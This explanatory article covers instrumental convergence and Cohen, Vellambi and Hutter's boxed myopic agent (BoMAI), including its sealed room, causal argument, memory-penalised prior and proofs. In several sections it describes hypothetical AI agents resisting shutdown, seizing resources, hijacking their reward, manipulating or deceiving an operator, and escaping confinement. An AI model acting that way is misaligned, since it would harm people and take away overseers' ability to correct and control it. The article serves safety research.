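# Benign AI agents: having no instrumental goals about the outside world, and what that means for the operator

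## Why an agent with a goal may seek power

In AI safety research, a benign agent is an artificial agent that has no instrumental goals about the outside world, meaning that it does not seek to use anything there as a means to its ends. Michael Cohen gave the word this meaning in 2019 to describe a design that he, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter set out in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent answers questions for a person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it receives before the door opens. The published paper calls such an agent "unambitious". Neither term means that the agent is kind or honest, and Cohen conceded that his guarantee does not cover what happens to the person in the room.

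The design is a response to an older argument that a capable agent with almost any goal would have some use for power, including power over people. That argument draws on a few ideas from machine learning and the theory of rational choice.

### How a reinforcement learner works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a score. At each timestep the program, called the agent, chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, which in Cohen's design is between 0 and 1. If the agent answers questions, the action might be a paragraph of text on a screen, the observation might be what the user types back, and the reward might be the user's score for the answer. An episode is a fixed number of timesteps.

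Cohen and colleagues break the method into three steps. First, people construct a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction with the agent. Second, they design an algorithm that learns to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. Third, they make sure that solving the task brings more reward than the agent could get in any other way. The first two steps are ordinary engineering, but the third causes problems.

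To choose well, the agent needs some idea of what follows from what. A world-model is a hypothesis about this: it takes everything that has happened so far, together with a possible next action, and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. It need not contain anything that a person would recognise as a picture of the world. A Bayesian agent keeps many world-models in play at once. It gives each model ν a prior weight w(ν), and after a history h it revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

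w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P_ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · P_ν′(h)

Here P_ν(h) is the probability that model ν gave to what happened, and the sum runs over all the models ν′. Models that predicted well gain weight at the expense of models that predicted badly. The agent then looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward over the period it counts, which may be one episode or its whole future. The length of that period matters a great deal.

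### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. For a reinforcement learner, the final goal is reward, and everything else it does, including the task its designers care about, is a means to that. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) calls actions that help with a wide range of objectives "convergently instrumental".

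None of these terms implies that an agent has feelings. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. This is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other aims, yet nobody would say they have a drive to fill out the form. Bostrom also argues that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so even a brilliant machine might have no aim beyond counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If he is right, we can infer little about a machine's final goal from its intelligence, though we may be able to infer something about the means it will choose.

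### The argument for instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument well known with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess.

Omohundro starts by assuming very little about the robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of his talk on the paper, he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it consists of neural networks or theorem provers. He then argues that such systems will come to behave like the rational agents of economics, because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel. Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone out to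 exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some of them. The rest of the argument does not require full rationality, only an agent that usually notices useful means and takes them.

The next premise is that the robot can make predictions about itself, such as what would happen if someone unplugged it, changed its program or gave it a faster processor.

A chess-playing robot can't win games if it is unplugged, and it will play less chess if someone rewrites its goal to include checkers. More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Much the same reasoning would apply to a robot that proved theorems or made paperclips.

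The last premise is that the goal includes no penalty for harming people. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and Omohundro (2013) writes in *Rational agents have universal drives* that nothing in a simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder. So when resisting the roboticist improves the robot's prospects, the robot has no reason to hold back. He concludes that such a robot will try to prevent people from switching it off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers have explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

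Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, and most later authors use his version. He argued that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and resources.

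His argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". He argues that limiting a goal in quantity or space, rather than in time, does not help much. An agent that is to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there are 32. An agent that cares only about one small volume of space could still harvest the cosmos beyond it to build defences for that volume and computers to plan its use. In both cases, outside resources can still serve the goal, and there is time for them to do so.

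### A formal version

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, turned the argument into a small mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state s_i. The agent chooses an action for every region at every timestep. It also holds a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there. Some actions use resources up and others produce new ones. The agent values the final state of the universe at

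U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

and picks the feasible course of action with the highest U. It is indifferent to region i if U_i is constant, so that no change in that region makes the total any larger or smaller. Whatever it does there is then purely instrumental.

Suppose that people live in region i and that the agent is indifferent to what happens there, so the region adds the same constant to the value of every strategy. Let u be the best total that the agent could reach in the other regions without additional resources. Suppose also that some course of action in region i yields a net gain in resources, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them, and that these resources would allow a plan elsewhere worth more than u. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from region i. A strategy that takes nothing from the region reaches at most u plus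 the constant, and a strategy that takes the resources and follows the plan reaches more, so the first cannot be optimal.

The result can still hold if the agent cares mildly about the inhabited region. If the agent values the best state of region i by Δu_i more than the worst, the result holds whenever the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δu_i.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which every region is a string of m cells, each containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which leaves an X and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. If region h has a weight of zero and the other regions start with at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the cells of h, or all but one. If h has a positive weight, the agent turns its cells into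 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, the agent disregards any preferences that residents of h might have about its cells.

In the model, an agent can take resources from both space and Earth, and it will take Earth's as long as it gains more than it uses up in taking them. This counters one optimist's argument that resources in space are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Others had argued that trade and cooperation are convergent goals too, which is true in the model only as long as trading brings in more than seizing would.

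The model is highly idealised. Its agent always finds the best strategy, which no real program can do. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. The agent decides for itself when to stop, so it always has time to benefit from investing resources in region i. The theorem applies only where resources from region i can support a better plan somewhere the agent cares about.

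Researchers dispute how much the thesis predicts about actual systems. Turner proves that when one branch of an environment contains a copy of the other and additional options, a larger number of reward functions favour the larger branch than the smaller one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts its predictive use, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and argues that none of the leading defences, including theorems like Turner's, establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support warnings of existential catastrophe. These objections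 challenge the thesis as a forecast, but even a weaker version means that a harmless-sounding goal does not assure a designer that an agent will not seek power.

### Reward hijacking

The argument is more specific for a reinforcement learner, because such an agent certainly has a use for whatever determines its reward. In the extreme case described by Cohen and colleagues, an agent that took over the world and neutralised everyone who might interfere could set its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its lifetime. Solving the task would then no longer be the best way to get reward, so the third step of the method would fail. They call this reward hijacking and consider it the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser.

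Whether an agent gains by attempting a takeover can depend on how far ahead it counts rewards. Suppose honest work earns it 0.8 per timestep. A takeover attempt would take 1,000 timesteps, during which the agent would earn nothing. It would succeed with probability 0.9 and bring 1 per timestep from then on, while a failed attempt would bring nothing. Over N timesteps, honest work yields 0.8N and the attempt yields an expected 0.9(N − 1,000), which is higher once N exceeds 9,000. An agent that counts only the next 500 timesteps has no reason to try, because a takeover would bring it no reward in that time.

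Omohundro had discussed a milder, related problem. If a chess robot's goal is to maximize the number in its win counter, it can increment the counter without playing chess, much as rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres gave up food to press a button. His remedy was to define the goal in terms of what the designers want to happen in the world. Reinforcement learning as it stands does not offer that remedy. Its reward signal is itself a kind of counter, which designers use because nobody knows how to write down the real aim. Unlike the rats, a capable agent would also have reason to worry that someone could take away its control of the reward.

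The clearest theoretical case is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised. AIXI is a Bayesian reinforcement learner whose world-models include every hypothesis a computer program could express. No computer could run it, but it shows what learning and planning would look like without practical limits.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes one of AIXI's hypotheses: "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". Its designers might prefer the hypothesis that reward depends on the quality of the work. The two make the same predictions as long as the person at the keyboard judges well and types accurately. If she means to enter a 3 but hits the 8, only the hypothesis about the key fits the reward AIXI received, so Bayes' rule shifts weight toward it. Because that hypothesis is true,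 it will probably come to dominate. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world, and the key with it, AIXI will find that policy and carry it out. Better training does not solve this problem, because AIXI is already planning well from a correct belief about where reward comes from.

### Confining the agent to answers

An obvious precaution is to let such a system act in the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) call a system restricted in this way an Oracle AI. They analyse and criticise several methods of controlling one, and find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

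An agent that only answers questions still acts on the world through its answers. Even if AIXI can only print text on a screen, its world-models cover what happens after the text appears, when somebody reads it, believes it, and builds the device it describes or runs the code it contains. If AIXI adds up reward over its whole future, then an answer that leads a reader to hand it control of the key is worth more to it than one that is merely correct. Omohundro had similarly noted that a capable system would treat barriers against self-modification as problems to solve. Confinement makes a takeover harder, perhaps much harder, but the takeover would be just as useful to the agent, because its usefulness depends on which rewards the agent counts and whether anything outside can affect them.

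Benson-Tilsen and Soares ended their paper by asking whether anyone could design a highly capable machine that pursues a simple goal, such as curing cancer, without any incentive to amass resources or resist modification by its operators. Cohen and colleagues claim to have constructed an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent that learns to collect reward at least as well as a human mentor and eventually comes to believe, correctly, that interfering with the outside world would not increase its reward.

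## What it means for an agent to be benign

Cohen and colleagues claim to have found an exception, a design they call BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The design depends as much on the room that holds the computer as on the algorithm. "Boxed" refers to that room, and "myopic" means that the agent counts only the reward it receives in the current episode.

### The sealed room

An operator enters a room with one door and starts an episode, and the door locks. At each timestep, BoMAI displays a string of text, up to some maximum length, on a screen. The operator types a reply, also of limited length, and enters a reward between 0 and 1. She may leave when the episode is over.

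The operator can leave the room early by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the computer completes the episode by filling each remaining timestep with an empty observation and a reward of 0. Suppose an episode has 20 timesteps and she presses the button after the twelfth, having given a reward of 0.7 each time. The agent's total is 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, and nothing that happens outside the room can change it. If she had stayed and kept giving 0.7, the total would have been 14, so the agent has a reason to keep her in the room. A time limit ensures that no episode lasts forever.

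The remaining timesteps must run before the door opens. Otherwise, the agent could send the operator on an errand in the twelfth timestep and benefit from the result in the fifteenth.

The operator's job is to score the agent's answers. Cohen and colleagues do not count her presence as a safety measure, and for simple tasks they would let a program give the reward. They want a person there because nobody knows how to write a program that can judge whether an argument is good or a research agenda is promising. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), the forum post in which Cohen presented the design for comment, gives an example of a task that needs no operator. A machine reads the agent's text as a sequence of amino acids, synthesises the protein, measures some feature of its behaviour and bases the reward on the result. Cohen added that this example is a reason to re-examine how impermeable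 the box is. That concern is justified, since the agent would then be designing physical objects as well as sentences.

Because the operator has to give the reward before she leaves the room, she can only set tasks she can score while inside it. She can score whether an answer sounds plausible to her, but Cohen conceded in the discussion that she cannot score whether the answer to a difficult question is true.

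The walls have to keep information in while the door is closed. The computer has no connection to the outside, and it runs a formally verified operating system, which is one mathematically proven to meet its specification. Cohen also described a possible room to the forum's readers. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a vacuum, a concrete box, a second vacuum, a second concrete box and finally a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. She types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass. If the pressure rises in either vacuum during an episode, which would mean matter had leaked out, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, apparently while the operator is still inside.

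### Why outside events cannot raise the reward

The informal argument that such an agent has no use for the outside world takes four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode.
2. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By that time, the agent has received all of the episode's rewards.
4. Affecting the outside world in any particular way is therefore no help in getting reward in the current episode.

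Cohen and colleagues also draw the argument as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from one quantity to another that it directly influences. During an episode, influence passes from the agent to its reward inside the room:

action → room, including the operator → observation and reward

Between episodes, and only then, the operator can go out and come back, which adds a longer path:

room at the end of episode i → outside world → room at the start of episode i + 1

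An action the agent takes in episode 40 can affect the world outside the room only after that episode ends, and the effects can return to the room only when episode 41 begins. These effects may well change the rewards of episode 41, for example if the operator tries out some advice, finds it useless and then judges the agent more harshly. But the agent ignores those rewards when it chooses its actions in episode 40, and by the time it counts them, it can no longer change those actions. The graph therefore has no path from an action, through the outside world, to a reward that the agent was trying to increase when it took the action.

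Cohen and colleagues use a term from Tom Everitt's work on causal influence diagrams to say that the agent has no "actionable intervention incentive" on the state of the outside world. This means roughly that the agent could gain nothing by controlling that state.

Both the myopia and the room are necessary. Without myopia, BoMAI would be like AIXI behind a text screen, with a strong incentive to use this episode's operator to secure rewards in later episodes. Without the room, short episodes would protect people only against slow takeovers. The agent in the earlier example counted rewards over only 500 timesteps, so it had nothing to gain from a takeover that took 1,000. If the takeover took only 50, the expected reward from attempting it would be 0.9 × 450 = 405, compared with 0.8 × 500 = 400 from honest work. The sealed room removes this incentive because a takeover of the outside world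 cannot begin until the episode's rewards are final.

The result of Benson-Tilsen and Soares also doesn't apply here, because their agent could use the resources it seized somewhere it cared about, while BoMAI could not bring any back into the room in time to use them.

An agent can be benign even if it knows about the outside world. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that this world exists without observing it directly. They argue that BoMAI would continue its task even if it were omniscient and knew exactly how to take over. Most proposals for confining an AI rely on safeguards that a more capable AI is more likely to defeat. If this argument is right, a more capable BoMAI has no more reason to escape than a less capable one. The room must still be secure, and the argument applies only to the world outside it. Any power BoMAI seeks would be within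 the room, where the operator is.

### Effect, incentive and belief

An agent with no instrumental goals about the outside world can still influence it, and would be useless if it couldn't. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said that he would send an eminent cancer researcher into the room to ask the agent for a research proposal, which she could then go and test.

The first is whether the agent affects the outside world, and it does. The researcher walks out with a plan, raises money, recruits patients and treats them, none of which would have happened in that form without the agent's text. People live longer if the plan is good, and she wastes several years if it is bad. These consequences are side effects, meaning that the agent did not choose its text to bring them about. Cohen acknowledged in the thread that nobody could rule out side effects in general, since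 the system is useful only because of them.

An agent has an incentive to affect the outside world only if doing so would raise its reward. Suppose two proposals look equally convincing to the researcher, so that either would earn a reward of 0.9, but one leads to a cure and the other to a laboratory accident. BoMAI is indifferent between them and breaks the tie arbitrarily. If the second proposal read slightly better and would earn 0.91, BoMAI would choose it, and the accident would have no effect on that choice. An agent with an incentive to affect the world might instead favour a proposal that required the researcher to build a particular device or run a particular program, because the device or program would later increase the agent's reward.

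BoMAI believes it has an incentive if, in the model it plans with, some outside event would raise its reward for the current episode. Because BoMAI has to learn this world-model, the belief could be false, but the agent would still plan for the event just as carefully as if the belief were true.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of how this might happen. They note that once the door has opened, the rewards are "set in silicon" rather than in stone, because the operator enters a number and the computer stores it in memory. One hypothesis is that the agent's reward is the number the operator enters, and another is that it is the number the computer has stored. Both fit the agent's experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second hypothesis, however, a research proposal could be worth more if it tricked the researcher into starting a process, after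 she left, that eventually changed a certain memory cell. The plan might fail completely, but an agent that expected it to work would still have chosen its proposal for its effect on the outside world.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "properly unambitious" when outside interventions are in fact useless to it. They add that to be actually unambitious, it must also believe this. A setup can therefore remove the incentive to intervene while the agent still believes that intervening would help it. They conclude informally that a causal diagram with nice properties does not guarantee an agent that behaves nicely.

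The design needs a room that is really sealed, so that the belief that keeps the agent harmless to the outside world is also true. One commenter on the post wondered whether the seal needs to work at all if the agent believes it does, since the agent acts on its beliefs. A false belief might keep the agent safe for a while. But BoMAI learns from experience, and its predictions about the course of action it actually follows become more and more accurate, so it could discover a leak that affected its rewards.

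A benign agent has no incentive to affect the outside world and does not believe it has one, but it may still affect the world a great deal.

### The formal definition

To prove anything about BoMAI's beliefs, Cohen and colleagues need a precise definition of a world-model that contains no incentive to affect the outside world. Roughly, they call a world-model benign if its rewards in episode i do not depend on outside events that depend on the actions of episode i.

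As it stands, that sentence makes no sense, because it contains what the paper calls a "type-error". A BoMAI world-model is a program, and the reward it outputs is a number in a computation, which cannot be the effect of a researcher building a device in another city. The program also need not contain a recognisable picture of the outside world that someone could inspect. The definition therefore has to connect the program's output with events in the world, and it does so in several stages.

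**Real-world feature.** A feature F assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world. It is a partial function, so there may be states for which it has no value:

F : states of the world ⇀ [0, 1]

One feature would be the fraction of the operator's cup that is full of coffee, which is undefined whenever she has no cup. Cohen and colleagues leave the exact definition of a "state of the world" to metaphysics.

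A feature F is **properly timed** if, whatever the agent does, F is defined at least once between any two consecutive actions. The agent receives one reward after each action, so a feature must have a value at least that often to serve as the reward. "The value of the reward provided to BoMAI since its last action" meets this condition, but the closing price of a share does not, because the agent may act many times in a day. F_(i,j) is the first value that F takes after the agent's action at timestep j of episode i.

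**To model.** A world-model ν models a properly timed feature F if its rewards match F in every possible case. For every infinite sequence of actions α, every timestep (i,j) and every value x,

P(F_(i,j) = x, in the real world, if the agent takes the actions α up to (i,j)) = P_ν(r_(i,j) = x, given the same actions)

The left side describes the world, and the right side describes the reward r that the program outputs. The two distributions have to be identical, even for actions that the agent has never tried and never will. When they are, an agent that maximises reward according to ν acts exactly as it would if it were trying to maximise F in the real world. We can then find out what the agent is trying to achieve by identifying F.

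**Benign.** The fifth definition in the paper combines these. A world-model ν is benign if it models a feature F such that F_(i,j) does not causally descend from any outside-world feature that itself causally descends from actions of episode i. With ⇝ for "causes, directly or through other events", there must be no outside-world feature G and no action a_(i,k) in the same episode for which

a_(i,k) ⇝ G ⇝ F_(i,j)

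Of the two hypotheses about reward, one is benign and the other is not. The first world-model models the reward that the operator gives after the agent's latest action. The agent's text influences this feature through the screen, her eyes and her fingers, all inside the room, so the world-model is benign. The second models the number that the computer stores as the latest reward, read just before the agent's next action. The two features agree during an episode if nobody interferes with the machine. But after the last action of an episode, the number is not read until just before the first action of the next, and the operator leaves the room and returns in between. During that interval, the agent's text could lead someone to alter the stored number. An action in episode i would then affect the last reward of episode i through an outside event, so the second world-model is not benign.

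The definition only forbids a world-model from taking account of outside events that the current episode's actions cause. A benign world-model can therefore take account of the operator's schooling, how she slept last night and what she read in the newspaper, all of which affect her judgement. It can even take account of her being in a bad mood because the previous episode's proposal failed. The agent caused that failure, but through its actions in an earlier episode.

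The definition also classes a world-model as non-benign if it matches no real-world feature exactly, even if its errors concern only the operator's spelling. "Non-benign" therefore covers models that are merely wrong as well as models that would lead the agent to scheme.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model to which it assigns the highest probability and plans with that one alone. An agent that plans with a benign world-model is unambitious, so BoMAI is unambitious if the model it picks is benign. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's learning leads it to such a model, but their proof relies on a further assumption about how much memory different models need.

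The definition of "benign" depends on concepts that nobody has made fully precise, such as the state of the world and causal descent between its features. Cohen and colleagues admit that defining a properly timed feature mathematically would be an enormous project, but argue that it only needs to be possible in principle. That seems fair for a theoretical result. However, nobody can use the definition to check whether a running system's world-model is benign, because this would require comparing the model with the real world under every possible sequence of actions.

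### The dispute over the word

Before Cohen adopted the word "benign", Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had been using it as a technical term since 2016 in essays on controlling AI. In his sense, roughly, a system is malign if it optimises for something at odds with what the people who have a stake in it want, and benign otherwise. His definition covers the system's aims in general, while Cohen's covers only what the agent would gain from events outside the room. An agent that got full marks by manipulating its operator could satisfy Cohen's condition but would be hard to call benign in Christiano's sense, because the operator presumably wants a good answer.

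In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, was concerned that the post gave "benign" a new meaning that matched neither informal usage nor "a previous technical definition", most likely Christiano's. He pointed out that an agent that was "benign" in the post's sense would hack the operator's mind to give itself maximum reward if it could.

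Cohen conceded the point about the operator and said he was open to other terminology. He defined benignity as not having outside-world instrumental goals, and gave "not existentially dangerous" as the intuition behind the term. Wei Dai thought both expressions still claimed a bit too much, because whatever the agent did to the operator's mind could have powerful effects once she left, even if the agent had not aimed at them. Cohen had set up a fund to reward useful criticism, and he later awarded Wei Dai $20 from it for the objection and the conversation that followed.

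Commenters suggested three replacements for "benign", including "unambitious" and "aligned". Here "aligned" meant that the agent's goals do not interfere with ours because they extend only to events in the room. This term would have made the confusion worse, since most researchers call a system aligned when it tries to do what people want, and BoMAI tries to get a high score.

The third suggestion, "domesticated", recalls a term of Bostrom's. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), "domesticity" means shaping a powerful AI's motivation by giving it final goals that limit the scope of its ambitions and activities. BoMAI comes close to this. Its final goal covers only the current episode, and the locked door limits what can serve that goal. But as the paperclip cases showed, Bostrom did not think a modest goal was enough to keep an agent's means modest, and BoMAI's goal would not be enough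 either without the door. "Domesticated" also suggests an animal that is safe to have in the house, but Cohen offered no guarantee of safety for the operator, who is in the room with BoMAI.

Cohen settled on "unambitious" for the new title, which he announced in an edit to the post dated 30 May 2019. The paper appeared under that title early the next year at AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence. He wrote that he suspected the agent was benign for its entire lifetime, but that the title said "unambitious" because this was what he had shown formally. He referred readers to an informal argument from "unambitious" to "benign" in the part of the paper on whether BoMAI would do its tasks properly, which discusses deceiving and threatening the operator.

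In that edit, "benign" is the stronger word. It seems to have moved back towards its everyday meaning and to include some assurance about how the agent treats the operator. In his reply to Wei Dai, Cohen had used it for an agent with no instrumental goals about the outside world, which the paper calls "unambitious". The paper applies "benign" only to world-models, and its main safety theorem, still called "Eventual Benignity", is about the models that BoMAI ends up with.

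## The proof that a boxed agent becomes benign, and its assumptions

The sealed room gives BoMAI no reason to affect the outside world, but BoMAI has to learn the world-model it acts on. In one candidate model, reward is the number the operator enters; in another, the memory model, it is the number stored in the computer. As long as nobody tampers with the computer, both models make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between their weights. If the memory model starts with more weight, it will still have more after a million episodes.

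The two models disagree only about things BoMAI has not done, such as printing a text that persuades the operator to go home and start a process that changes the cell. Predictions about what the agent does are "on-policy", and predictions about what it might have done instead are "off-policy". Experience corrects the on-policy predictions, but it can't correct an off-policy prediction until the agent tries the action, and the designers would rather BoMAI never tried this one. The problem is easy to overlook. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that it took him months to notice the memory model.

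Since data cannot separate the two models safely, Cohen and colleagues build a preference for the harmless one into the prior.

### A prior that charges for memory

Because BoMAI plans with its most probable world-model alone, the designers need only make sure that the memory model never comes first.

Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a finite table of rules. It reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on an output tape. It also has two work tapes, an unlimited one and a short one with ℓ cells.

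During an episode, the machine can work only on the short tape, because the head on the unlimited tape cannot move. Between episodes, it can work on both tapes but cannot write any output.

A benign model fits this scheme easily. When BoMAI prints a research proposal, the model uses the short tape to compute the operator's reaction, then writes her reply and the reward she gives. After the episode's last reward, it uses the unlimited tape to compute what she does at home, how the experiment goes and what mood she is in when she returns. It then writes a description of the room on the short tape for the next episode. The model treats the outside world as frozen while the door is closed. This doesn't make it less accurate, because no information leaves the room during the episode. A finite tape is enough because the room has a finite number of possible states.

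The memory model cannot put its work off in this way. Its last reward depends on what happens after the door opens, yet it must write that reward before the phase between episodes begins. So it has to work out the operator's journey home, the process she starts and the fate of the memory cell on the short tape. The prior charges for every cell of that tape:

w(ν) ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

The weight also depends on which machine computes the model, though the 2020 paper does not specify how. If two models are equal in that respect but one needs ten more cells, the larger model starts with 1/1,024 of the smaller one's weight at β = 0.5, and 1/10^10 at β = 0.1. If both make the same on-policy predictions, experience never reduces this disadvantage.

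When two models' predictions differ, experience reduces the disadvantage that the memory penalty gives the larger model. Suppose an accurate model needs ten more cells than a crude one and gives twice as much probability to what happens in each episode. At β = 0.1, it starts behind by a factor of 10^10 and takes the lead after 34 episodes, since 2^34 is about 1.7 × 10^10. It can catch up because the memory penalty applies only once, while its relative weight doubles every episode. If it needed a million more cells, catching up would take about 3.3 million episodes. A harsher penalty also lengthens this delay, so BoMAI learns more slowly.

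### From the prior to the theorem

Let μ be a perfectly accurate world-model, and let Space(ν) be the number of cells on the short tape of model ν. Lemma 1, the first step of the safety proof, concerns only memory. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually stops choosing models with more space than μ. This holds for any policy BoMAI follows.

The proof combines all the models that need more space than μ into one weighted average, ρ. Since μ is the true model, ρ can outpredict it only by luck. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's, for any number c, the probability that ρ's likelihood is at least c times μ's in infinitely many episodes is at most 1/c. If β is small enough, μ starts with more than c times the weight of ρ. A model that needs more space than μ can then have the largest weight infinitely often only if ρ's likelihood is more than c times μ's infinitely often,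 which has a probability below 1/c.

We can roughly estimate how small β has to be. Suppose the prior multiplies β^ℓ by a share p for each machine, and the shares add up to 1. The combined weight of the heavy models is then β / ((1 − β)p) times the weight of μ, where p is the share of the machine that computes μ. For the proof to work, β must therefore be below roughly p/c. If simpler machines get larger shares, as is usual, a machine that takes 1,000 bits to describe might have a share of about 2^−1000. With c = 1,000, β would then be about 2^−1010, and in the earlier example every additional cell would delay the accurate model by some 1,010 episodes. The right β can't be calculated, because nobody knows the program that computes the true world.

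Lemma 1 keeps out models that use a lot of memory. To get from there to benign models, Cohen and colleagues need the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that, for small enough ε, every non-benign world-model that is ε-accurate uses more space than μ. A world-model is ε-accurate after a given episode if, for every possible event in BoMAI's entire future under its actual policy, the probability it gives is within ε of the true one. This condition is strict, since even a small error would violate it if it recurred in every episode, because the errors would add up.

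The main result, Theorem 5, then states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI plans with a benign model in every episode after some point approaches 1. The argument is by contradiction:

1. From some episode on, the model BoMAI chooses is ε-accurate. Hutter's work on sequence prediction guarantees this with probability 1, as long as the true model is among the candidates.
2. From some episode on, the chosen model uses no more space than μ. By Lemma 1, the probability of this approaches 1 as β shrinks.
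3. Suppose that BoMAI later chooses a non-benign model. The model is ε-accurate, so by the Space Requirements Assumption it uses more space than μ.
4. This contradicts the second step, so the chosen model must be benign.

The proof is short because it relies heavily on the assumption. If one non-benign model were accurate and used no more memory than μ, the third step would fail.

### Evidence for the assumption

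The assumption rests on the intuition that modeling a room and a city takes more memory than modeling the room alone. To show that this could be studied with data, Cohen and colleagues used the September 2019 public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard environments for testing reinforcement learners. For each environment, they chose the agent with the smallest memory among those that scored above the median and used a neural network. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and an environment's size by the number of dimensions in its state.

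| Environment | State dimensions | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments tend to go with wider networks, but this is very weak evidence. There are only ten data points, and the networks for the two 24-dimensional environments differ in width by a factor of four. The width 64 appears three times, which may reflect programmers' habits more than what the environments require. Several entries use methods such as deep Q-learning, whose networks are not world-models because they estimate how good an action is and do not predict what the environment will do next. Cohen and colleagues say they "certainly do not claim to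 settle the matter". They suggest comparing an environment with a second one that strictly contains it, which would be closer to a room with and without a world around it, but they found no data of that kind. Even a clean trend would leave the assumption open, because the assumption is about every possible program.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, had objected to an earlier form of the assumption, which concerned computing time. To predict how the operator will score a proposal, a model may have to simulate her imagining what would happen if she tried it. A model of the room would then already contain a rough prediction of what would happen outside, which a memory model could reuse. Cohen awarded Krueger $20 and replied that a memory model might save some computing time this way, but that the operator's imagination would leave out much of what an accurate model needs.

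The difficulty seems greater for memory than for time, since a program can reuse memory cells but not time steps. After the operator types her last reply, the program can use the cells that described her to describe her street. A detailed simulation of a city would not fit in the memory used for one room, but a crude sketch of the relevant events might. A model with a wrong sketch can also be non-benign, since the definition of benign requires an exact match with some real-world feature.

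### The human mentor

An agent that did nothing would be safe, so Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI becomes good at getting reward. To do so, it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Letting it choose its own experiments would be dangerous. Cohen wrote in the forum discussion that an agent driven by curiosity would have to "try killing everyone just to check" whether that was a cheat code.

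BoMAI instead hands some episodes over to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. In these episodes the mentor chooses every action while BoMAI observes the results. The probability that it calls the mentor for a given episode is

p = min(1, η · IG)

where η is a positive constant and IG is the expected information gain, a measure of how much BoMAI expects the episode to change its beliefs. It counts beliefs about the world and about the mentor's way of choosing actions.

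Theorem 1 limits how often this happens by showing that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the total information it can expect to gain is also finite. Its expected gain from each episode is at least p times IG, which is at least proportional to p². A probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem, since the squares add up to about 1.64. At that rate, BoMAI would call the mentor about 14 times in the first million episodes and would never stop entirely. The proof's limit may be enormous, however, because it is inversely proportional to the prior weights of the true world and of the mentor's true policy.

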